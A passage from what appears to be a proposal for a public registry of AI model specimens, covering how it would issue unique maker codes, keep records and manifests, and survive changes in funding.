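The registry's first job would be to issue makers' codes and make sure no two are the same, even ignoring capitals. The registry could be a public table with one column for the code and another for the laboratory. Judging by the worm curator's workload, one person could probably maintain it in a few hours a month.

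It would also have to keep a record for each specimen, or at least a link to a manifest that the maker keeps with the weights. Software could reject a record if the field for the parent, base model or hash is empty, or if the laboratory has already used its number. Staff would link synonyms, mark withdrawn specimens and keep sealed entries closed until an agreed date. They should never delete a record or reuse a name. Specimens that researchers already share would need records too. *SLAI T-Rex* shows that this is feasible, because its tools can add training runs that predate the system.

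The registry doesn't have to store weights, so it could list a specimen too dangerous to release. It also doesn't have to approve names, decide whether a model is misaligned or choose between competing categories. Each of those tasks would need experts and steady funding, and funding can disappear quickly, as it did for the worm and fly databases. If anyone can download the table of codes and the public records, another group can take over when the money runs out. Until another group does, laboratories that already have codes can keep numbering their own specimens.
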